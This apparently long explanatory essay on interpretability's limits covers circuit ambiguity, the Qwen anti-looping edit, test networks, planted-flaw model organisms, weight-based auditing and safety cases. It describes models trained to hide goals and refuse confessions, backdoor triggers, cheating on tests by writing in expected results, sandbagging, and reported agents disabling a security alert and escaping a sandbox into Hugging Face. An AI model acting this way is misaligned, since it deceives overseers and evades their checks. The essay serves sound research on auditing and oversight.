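Evidence from the right rung may still fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet. Similarly, if the sentiment of a set of texts always changes together with the topic, no analysis of those texts can separate how the model treats sentiment from how it treats topic. The evidence then supports only a claim about the group of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish.

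### How many explanations one network can have

Maxime Méloux and colleagues set out to count such groups in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained MLPs on simple logical functions, such as reporting whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

Researchers usually either find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret it, or write down an algorithm and then search the network for places where interchange interventions support it. Neither approach gave a unique answer. One small network could contain dozens of circuits that each did the task perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in hundreds of ways. More than one algorithm passed the interchange test on the same network, and an algorithm could pass in several places.

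Redundancy is one likely source of this variety. If either of two units is enough to compute the answer, a circuit with only the first works, and so does a circuit with only the second. Interpretation adds more choices, because a logic gate uses only 0 and 1 but a unit can take many values, and the researcher has to decide which of them count as 1.

It is hard to say whether passing an experiment is better or worse evidence of the mechanism in large networks. A richer task rules out more of the simple algorithms, but a larger network has more places where a given algorithm could seem to fit.

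Nobody can find out which mechanism a large network uses by testing every possible circuit. Even 60 units have 2⁶⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁸, and testing a billion per second would take 36 years. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They proved that many versions of the circuit search problem are intractable for MLPs, including finding the smallest circuit that does a task. This means no method can solve all cases in a reasonable time, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. For many versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

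These results concern the worst case, so a method might still do well on the networks that training tends to produce. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some more modest searches are feasible. For example, a researcher can remove units one at a time until the network fails at the task, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit can do the task and includes at least one unit it needs. But removing the units in another order might produce a different circuit, and the search doesn't show how many others there are.

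### Translations that fit any algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any network to any algorithm.

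If every input produces distinct activations at some layer, a flexible translation between activations and the algorithm's variables can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and computes the variables from that input. When the researcher sets the variable S to 9, the translation returns whatever activations will make the rest of the network give the required output. The translation is then performing the computation that the network is hypothesized to perform.

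Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights, which can't correctly complete the sentence about Mary and John. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100 per cent.

Random networks can look interpretable by measures besides saliency maps. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). An automatic procedure described each feature in words and scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

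If an untrained network gets the same score as the trained one, the score is no evidence of anything the trained network learned. The descriptions could still be true, because random weights preserve some of the structure of the text, so a feature that responds to a particular word may be real in both networks.

### Reading the Qwen edit

The MIT report on weight-space programming, by Takehi and colleagues, also described an edit to an existing language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 word-pieces, and it scored 7.9 per cent.

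GPT-6 Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 rounds of practice problems, but could not use gradients. It traced the loops to one direction, a pattern of activations that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write. It then changed 131,072 weights (0.016 per cent of the total) to counteract that pattern. The score rose to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1 per cent.

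Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's score went from 6.8 per cent to at most 7.7, which was not a significant gain. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated both attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 and again found a large gain for Qwen but none for Gemma.

These results support the claim that changing those weights makes Qwen finish more of its answers and get more of them right, with these sampling settings and this limit. They also suggest that Qwen could already do much of the mathematics. The Gemma result alone is weak evidence for that, because Gemma is a different, smaller model and Astra may have missed an edit that would have helped. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) provides a more direct check, in which the unedited Qwen scored 41.0 per cent with its written reasoning switched off. So most of the gain came from removing an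 obstacle rather than adding an ability.

It is much less clear that Astra found the cause of the loops, because two edits that act in other parts of the network also stopped many of them.

| Edit | Where it acts | MATH-500 score, same limit |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's | Layers 15 and 19 | 48.1% |
| Claude's, in Kundu's replication | The output | 58.1% |
| Syed's, found by gradient descent | Mostly the first three layers | 45.7% |

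(Syed counted only finished answers. By that rule, Astra's edit scored 52.1 per cent when Syed ran it.)

Claude's edit changed the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the reasoning. It also scaled down the final activations, which makes the model's choice of each next word more random. That scaling alone raised the score from 6.7 per cent to between 20.9 and 22.1. Kundu also ran the unedited model once with a more random sampling setting, and it scored 19.6 per cent. The loops therefore depend partly on the sampling settings, which are not part of the weights. Goworek and colleagues report another writer's finding that Astra's edit helps much less under other sampling settings, but they did not rerun that experiment.

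Syed's edit changed 1,398 weights, using the model's own correct answers as training data. Many of these weights sit where the activations hardly vary from one word to the next, so changing them has nearly the same effect as adding a constant to the activations. If looping required the direction that Astra found, an edit that stops the loops should weaken the activity along that direction, but Syed's edit left it almost unchanged on looping texts. The units that Astra edited do write 40 to 56 per cent more along this direction in looping texts than in finished ones, but that is an association, and the activity could be a by-product of looping.

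Astra's edit was also a stranger intervention than it first appeared. The original report described it as subtracting the direction. Syed worked out from the published weights that the change is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where W holds the edited weights and u is the direction. Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove the signal along u. Subtracting it six times multiplies the signal by −5, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. That could disturb later layers in ways that simply removing the signal would not, so the rise in the score says little about what the original signal was doing.

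The location of Astra's edit is also weak evidence of which mechanism the network uses, because an edit of that size can succeed in random positions. When Syed trained 139,750 randomly placed weights, slightly more than Astra had changed, Qwen's score with a limit of 4,096 word-pieces rose from 15.4 to 43.4 per cent. Position did matter when Syed trained only 1,398 weights, with random positions giving 16.3 per cent and positions chosen using the gradient giving 42.9.

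A higher score does not show that the editor understood the network either. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit may come from search instead. Astra's runs with 10 and 25 rounds of practice reached only 12.3 and 14.1 per cent, which would fit either a search that needed many attempts or a careful diagnosis that needed more data. Goworek and colleagues also note that most conditions in the MIT report were run only once.

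An average result also can't show whether an edit changed the answer to a particular problem. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Syed's largest edit turned 605 wrong answers into right ones and 44 right answers into wrong ones. Because the model picks its words partly at random, some of those answers might have changed without any edit.

### What experimenters can reply

Defenders of experiments can limit which translations they accept. Most researchers allow only linear ones, which read a variable as a weighted sum of activations. A weighted sum is too simple to serve as a lookup table for arbitrary inputs, so this rule blocks the construction that Sutter and colleagues used. But adopting the rule means assuming that networks store information in this form, which needs its own evidence. The rule also doesn't exclude the adding network or the idle route, because every swap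 in those cases used a simple average, which is a weighted sum.

Controls with random networks address the results of Heap and colleagues, and those of Sutter and colleagues, who matched random language models to an algorithm. If a method scores as well on a random network as on the trained one, researchers can discard the score. Kundu used such a control when asking Claude to say what networks did from their weights alone. Ten of the networks were untrained, and Claude identified all ten. Syed used random positions as the same kind of control for an edit. But researchers can't use these controls to choose among the many circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, because all of those circuits were in the same trained network.

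New inputs can distinguish between explanations that agree on the old ones. For instance, some of the pruned circuits for choosing a pronoun failed when both people in the sentence had the same gender. New inputs can also show that a flexible translation has only memorised its training examples, although a translation that had learned the task itself might still pass. New inputs are less useful for testing the networks of Méloux and colleagues, because a function of two bits has only four possible inputs.

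In such cases researchers need a different kind of evidence from the test's scores. The weights of the adding network show that a, b and c go separately into the output unit, which refutes all three accounts of an intermediate sum. Recording unit 2 during ordinary runs exposes the idle route, because the unit is always zero. Large networks are harder to check this way, but researchers can at least compare the activations after a patch with those that normally occur.

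Stating the assumptions doesn't rule out rival explanations, but it shows researchers which of these checks to run. If Takehi and colleagues had stated that their edit removed a signal and did nothing else, anyone with the published weights could have tested that assumption and found it false.

Experimenters can also deny that they need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, since an explanation may be good enough if it allows people to predict and control the network. Any of the three edits might be enough for someone who wants Qwen to stop looping. However, edits that seem interchangeable under one set of conditions can give different results under another. When Syed counted only the answers that finished within 4,096 word-pieces instead of 32,768, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent and the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5 per cent.

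## What purpose-built test models show about ordinary ones

Nobody knows for certain why Qwen loops, so nobody can say whether Astra's diagnosis is right. But if researchers build a network with a mechanism or flaw they chose, they can apply a method for finding such things and check the diagnosis against what they put in. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

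### Programs compiled into transformers

Tracr compiles a program in RASP, the language of Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs, into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable its own place in the list of activations. An operation at a single position becomes an MLP, and a "select" followed by an "aggregate" becomes an attention head. Tracr then arranges these pieces in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

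One example program reports, at each position, what share of the symbols so far are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The indices are position numbers, so the second line selects the current position and all earlier ones. The compiled transformer has 14 activations at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The transformer processes the input "x a c x" as follows.

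1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the design has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer sets is_x to 1 at the first and last symbols.
3. A head in the second attention layer averages is_x over the symbols so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into frac_prevs.
4. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the network outputs the values in frac_prevs.

The head can take a plain average because Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0. A selected position therefore gets e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as much weight as an unselected one, and the selected positions share the weight equally.

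Researchers can check a method's answer against the known circuit, which consists of the first MLP layer and the head in the second attention layer. A method that includes the first attention layer or leaves out the MLP is wrong.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own place, whereas trained networks often spread a feature over many units. A method that examined one activation at a time might do well on compiled networks and badly on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar". They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have, so failing on a compiled network doesn't prove that a method would fail on a trained one.

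They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. The network above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its mechanism changed, so the program no longer described exactly how it worked. The compiled version marks each number's destination by switching on one of several activations, while the compressed version apparently uses the size of a single activation.

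### Training a network to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to follow a given program. They first chose which part of the network would hold each of the program's variables. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in the program and the network, and penalised the network if the outputs differed.

This alone would not determine the mechanism. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the unit assigned to its variable holds 3x. Two other units hold x and −x, and the output adds all three units and 2. Every swap of the assigned unit gives the right result, but swapping just one of the others changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap parts that have no role in the program and penalise any change that results. They train until both kinds of swap always give the right output on a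 separate set of inputs.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. One follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, and the other 85 follow Tracr programs. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network than those of a compiled one.

They used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, scoring each method on how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the network's other connections.

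| Method | How it looks for the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter | Joint best |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points | Joint best |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Learns a switch for each connection | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing, parts | Learns a switch for each part | Clearly worse than ACDC |
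| Plain attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient | Poor |

Earlier tests on a few tasks, including some with Tracr networks, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. InterpBench found one, at least for small networks that do one simple task.

However, the way Gupta and colleagues built the networks may have caused some of the failures. Subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching rely on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. The two methods might do better on ordinary networks.

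Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely correct either. Replacing parts outside the circuit with their average values had no effect on the output, but setting them to zero changed it. Many researchers, however, consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models could add more varied test cases, but someone would still have to show that these are relevant to ordinary networks.

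### Models with a planted flaw

Nobody can compile a whole language model from a program, so researchers fine-tune a finished model (train it further) until it has a flaw they have chosen. They call the result a model organism, after the animals and plants that biologists use in experiments. The researchers know the flaw but not the mechanism behind it, so they can check whether an auditor has found the flaw but not whether the auditor is right about what causes it.

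In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it without knowing what it was. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and the researchers had also trained the language model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. One technique was to inspect which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. Another, which needs no access to the activations, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message might include information the model had learned to leave out of its replies as an assistant.

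People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. They made each model by planting one of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which explicitly penalised confessions.

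The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

Tools that examine or change activations were less useful. Among models given the weaker training against confession, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for those trained on documents, but made little difference for those trained on conversations. After the stronger training, they reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but this often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3 per cent.

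Relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to criticism of government regulation, and the investigator found a planted hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. In another, the features were related to programming-contest problems, but the investigator did not discover that the model cheated on impossible ones by writing in the expected test results.

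Building a model with a deliberately planted flaw proves that a language model can have that flaw without readily admitting it. If an audit then finds the flaw, this proves that the tools worked on that model. The audit doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such a flaw, or whether the same tools would find it then. The investigator also knew that there was something to find, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is.

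### Traces of the planting

The fine-tuning itself may give the flaw away. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the flaw. For each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated

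δ = average of (activation after planting − activation before planting)

The researchers then added a multiple of δ to the planted model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about a method for baking cakes.

An AI agent that saw such results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the results identified it for only 39 per cent.

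Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a network can reduce its loss by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. They tested this on three models by replacing the activity along δ with the original model's activity. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies.

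The researchers found little or no trace of this kind in models that had gone through broad training for chat. A tool that depends on the trace could therefore do very well on models with planted flaws but miss a flaw that arose during broad training. To reduce the trace, the researchers recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones already weakened the trace considerably, but some models then learned the false facts less well.

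### The same flaw, planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, some versions might have been easier to detect because the quirk was stronger.

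Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model. The most realistic method instead changes part of the data in the model's original preference training, the stage that teaches it to favour one answer over another. The changed data is meant to resemble data that would have produced the quirk naturally.

How easily the researchers could detect a quirk still varied widely. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its results on the realistic versions were the worst or second worst in nearly every comparison. Quirks were also hard to find when a model had learned them by imitating the answers of a model with planted quirks. The oracle was right 16.3 per cent of the time on these models, compared with 41.1 per cent on models trained directly.

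Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy. Across eight comparisons, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two, and changed little in four. Szablewski and colleagues used as much unrelated text as relevant text, far more than the smallest amount that had weakened the trace in Minder and colleagues' experiments. This remedy is therefore less reliable than it first appeared.

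The order of difficulty also changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Chance in training probably isn't the main reason, because shuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk the researchers retested. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread on a much larger model. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3 per cent on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

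A good score on one model with a planted flaw is therefore weak evidence about the same flaw in another model. Harder-to-find flaws are not necessarily more like natural ones, and Szablewski and colleagues did not compare their models with any whose flaws arose naturally.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Some language models have developed faults that nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier observations of deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Qwen's loops are a less dramatic example. Such cases are evidence against the objection that flaws exist only where researchers plant them, but they make poor tests of an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues had this difficulty with Llama, which already had quirks of its own. An investigator could correctly report one of these but get no credit because researchers had not planted it.

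Other models fall between planted and natural cases. Researchers fine-tuned them on bad advice about one subject, and they began to misbehave on others too, although the training data contained no examples of this wider misbehaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three such models, trained on medicine, finance and sport. Between 27 and 35 per cent of their answers to questions outside these subjects were misaligned. These models were still narrowly fine-tuned, however, and Minder and colleagues found traces of this fine-tuning in models of this kind as well.

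*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which the training data contain no examples of the flaw. The model learns only from conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model agrees, and the researchers then check whether it also agrees with wrong answers. This is closer to how a fault might arise in ordinary training, since a developer could reward agreement without realising what else the model would learn.

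The same work gives the main reason for planting flaws, which is that researchers studying natural misbehaviour often don't know the truth about it and can't easily control other influences. Gupta and colleagues add that a method which can't find a single circuit in a small network will not give faithful results on a leading language model. This presumption is reasonable, though the small gradients in their own networks show how a method could fail on a test model and still work elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which models with planted flaws best represent future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

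We still have little direct evidence that results from purpose-built models carry over to ordinary ones. To evaluate InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues removed the parts of networks that ACDC had rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. InterpBench's networks showed a pattern closer to that of ordinary networks than Tracr's did. This is evidence that ACDC behaves similarly on InterpBench's networks and ordinary ones, but not that the circuits it finds in ordinary networks are correct.

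*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking how natural a planted language model's activations are before using the model as a test. This check might exclude models with obvious traces of fine-tuning, but it would not solve a practical problem that Szablewski and colleagues identify, which is that many leading models have no natural reference model for comparison. Their best results generally came from comparing a planted model with a reference, such as the version before planting, and their tools often did poorly without one.

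## What a safety claim needs beyond an account of the mechanism

Even if researchers have explained one part of an ordinary model and nobody disputes the explanation, a developer who wants to release the model still has to argue from "this part does X" to "this system will not do Y".

Take the earlier example of an assistant that, its developer claims, will not send customers' records to outsiders. Imagine that researchers have found a circuit that recognises requests for records and makes the model refuse them. The chance that a record gets out is then

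P(record sent) = P(sent while the circuit is active) + P(sent while it is inactive)

An account of the circuit helps researchers estimate the chance that a record gets out while the circuit is active, which is small if an active circuit almost always leads to a refusal. But records can also get out while the circuit is inactive. It may fail to recognise a request, perhaps one in an unusual language, or there may be no request at all. For example, the model might paste a record into a web search while helping a customer, or attach the wrong file to an email. Even researchers who understand the circuit perfectly can't tell from it how often records get out while it is inactive. To find out, they have to cover every relevant input and every part of the system, including the parts that nobody has explained.

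A safety claim is easier to refute than to establish by examining a network's internals. If researchers find a circuit that copies records into outgoing messages whenever a certain phrase appears, the claim that the system doesn't leak records is false, and they don't need to examine the rest of the network.

A part can also work as intended and still contribute to harm. The news site HeadTopics describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled a security alert. A researcher could have correctly explained how the agent recognises and obeys instructions, but the harm also depended on the software around the network, which allowed the agent to switch off the alert.

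Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing that software. For example, an assistant with no access to the records can't send them, whatever its network does. Compact proofs cover every input in a stated set, but nobody has produced a useful one for a whole language model.

### What tests of behaviour can establish

Testing the whole system also tests its unexplained parts, because they are all present when it runs. But testers can try only some of the possible inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company can't put a model in every environment the model might encounter, and so relies on tests and observations in more limited settings.

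Tests can still put a limit on how common a failure is. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n independent trials produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but these trials can't show it. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

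The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 3,000 trials count as only about 30 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that use resembles the tests. If one user in a thousand writes in a way the testers never tried, and the system always fails for that user, the failure rate is 0.1 per cent however many other tests it passes. Malicious users make this worse because they look for failures and share the ones they find. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests because a model may behave differently as a conversation develops. For example, it may answer well at first and then give harmful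 information after the user gradually changes the context. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

One remedy is to draw the tests from real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that takes anonymised conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. The researchers tried it on four models with about 1.3 million conversations and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a type of misbehaviour became significantly more or less frequent between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from its release.

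That is a real improvement, especially since the GPT-5.4 predictions could have been publicly proven wrong. But predicting whether a problem will grow is easier than showing that it is rare enough. A harm that occurs in one conversation in ten million would probably not appear among 1.3 million, and old conversations don't include things that people will try only with a more capable model.

### Auditing a model from its weights alone

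In principle, an auditor who reads a model's weights doesn't need to guess which input will cause trouble. Takehi and colleagues, who reported the Breakout network, suggested that language models might find hidden problems in other models by reading their weights, without running them, and Goworek and colleagues tried this.

Researchers trained two small language models with 190 million weights each. One model's training data included poisoned examples that taught it to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra received both sets of weights as text files and had to identify the poisoned model. It could read and write files but couldn't run code. In a second version of the task, the researchers made the poisoned model by training a copy of the clean one a little further on poisoned examples.

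The next tests used adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. Two harmless adapters made a model talk as if to a child or help in a gloomy, reluctant way. Two malicious ones made it lie all the time or run a scam. Astra had to pick out the malicious adapter from a pair with one of each kind. In the hardest task, one adapter was harmless and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all help when a keyword appeared.

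| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned during training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Goworek and colleagues accept that 7 out of 10 is not good evidence of beating chance. The stronger results come from repeated runs on very few models. Four adapters make only four harmless-malicious pairs, so 23 correct answers are evidence mainly about those pairs.

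Astra never identified a trigger or what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did. In all ten runs with the model poisoned during training, it noticed that a few special symbols, which rarely occur in ordinary text, had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched weights in the other. It wrongly concluded that these symbols were the trigger. Their weights had probably been trained because the symbols appeared in the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. With the model poisoned after training, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for ending a text and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

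So Astra gave the right verdict on the first model for a reason that had little to do with the danger. If the gibberish had consisted of ordinary words, this clue would probably have disappeared while the backdoor remained. A harmless model that had seen the rare symbols in its training data would have appeared to have a backdoor. An auditor who knew the mechanism could say which keyword to block and whether it led to gibberish or something worse, but Astra could identify only a suspicious difference between the two models. Astra also had advance information that there was something to find, as did the investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits.

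The ban on running code was severe. Other researchers have reported success at similar tasks with Python or on much smaller networks, and Goworek and colleagues expect programming tools to help. Even so, if an audit only flags a model, someone else still has to find out what is wrong with it.

### Does it matter why a method works?

For some purposes, it is enough to detect a problem without explaining it. A smoke alarm is useful to people who know nothing about combustion, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar approach, now called pragmatic interpretability, and proposed judging interpretability methods by whether they help with measurable tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe this as improving methods against measurable proxies, whereas others had treated understanding the model's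 internals as a goal in itself.

An explanation can satisfy its author for years without being right, as happened with saliency maps. Measuring their performance on a task would have exposed the problem sooner. Measurement also allows a fair comparison with simpler methods. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools for finding planted flaws, a simple tool that ignored the model's activations did best. Someone who valued insight for its own sake might never have run that comparison, and might have kept recommending worse-performing tools.

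It is hard to know when success on the measured task will carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which it did not carry over. A simple classifier may accurately read a property from a model's activations, even though changing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change the behaviour. Removing a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test set, but the same circuit may prove brittle on other kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues do not reject the pragmatic approach, but they want its users to state which causal claim a method supports and under what conditions the result should transfer.

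The harms people fear most are hard to measure because there are few examples of them. Researchers have no collection of real catastrophes caused by models more capable than today's, so they have to use planted flaws or milder incidents instead. A detector tuned on planted flaws may have learned to recognize traces of the planting rather than the flaws themselves. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI warns that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next, more capable one.

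If researchers understood why a detector works, they could say what would make it fail. Anyone who had found that Astra's clue came from the gibberish would have known not to rely on it for a different kind of attack. The most ambitious version of this is what the online guide *Safety Cases* calls an understanding safety case, in which people analyse a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

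Nobody is close to fully understanding a language model, and a partial understanding can't certify that a model is safe, because the danger may lie in the part we don't understand. The pragmatic position therefore seems right for someone choosing what to build this year. It is a much weaker basis for claims about models and situations that nobody has measured, where only a reason to expect the old result to hold can support a prediction.

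### Arguing that a system is acceptably safe

Engineers in other fields rarely rely on one kind of evidence to decide whether a system is safe. In several safety-critical industries, they write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a main claim into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Because the system only has to be "acceptably" safe, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties the argument to a particular way of deploying the system, so a case for a chatbot would not automatically cover the same model with access to a bank account.

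Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group the possible arguments for advanced AI into four categories:

- the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe
- the measures that control it are strong enough to prevent one
- the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm mostly needs tests of behaviour. If a model can't complete the steps of a cyberattack even with expert help, its developers don't need to know why. But the argument weakens as models improve. In a set of hypothetical safety cases, Anthropic considers a model whose developers can't rule out that it has a catastrophic capability, can deliberately do badly on capability tests, or can undermine the monitoring. A failed task would then be poor evidence of inability, because the model might have failed on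 purpose.

An argument from control can hold even if the model is malicious. It depends on evidence about whether monitors notice a harmful action and whether anyone can stop it in time.

Knowledge of the mechanism would help most with an argument from trustworthiness, but even there it would cover only part of the case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what else is necessary. It imagines an AI agent that learns to be honest through debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The case depends on four claims:

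1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Finding the mechanism that makes this agent tell the truth would be strong evidence that it is honest now. But the sketch relies on further training during deployment to keep the agent honest, and that training changes the weights, so claim 3 needs evidence about a network that doesn't exist yet. Claim 4 depends on the agent's job, because an occasional false statement does little damage if the agent suggests experiments that scientists will check, but a great deal if it approves changes to a power station.

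The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees two possible uses for interpretability in a safety case. Researchers could use it only to detect misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They would then need other support for the detector's accuracy, for example from a red team that deliberately tries to defeat it. More ambitiously, they could use interpretability to remove the misalignment. Either way, AISI expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results, however well organized the argument is.

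### What laboratories rely on now

OpenAI is the best-documented current example. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

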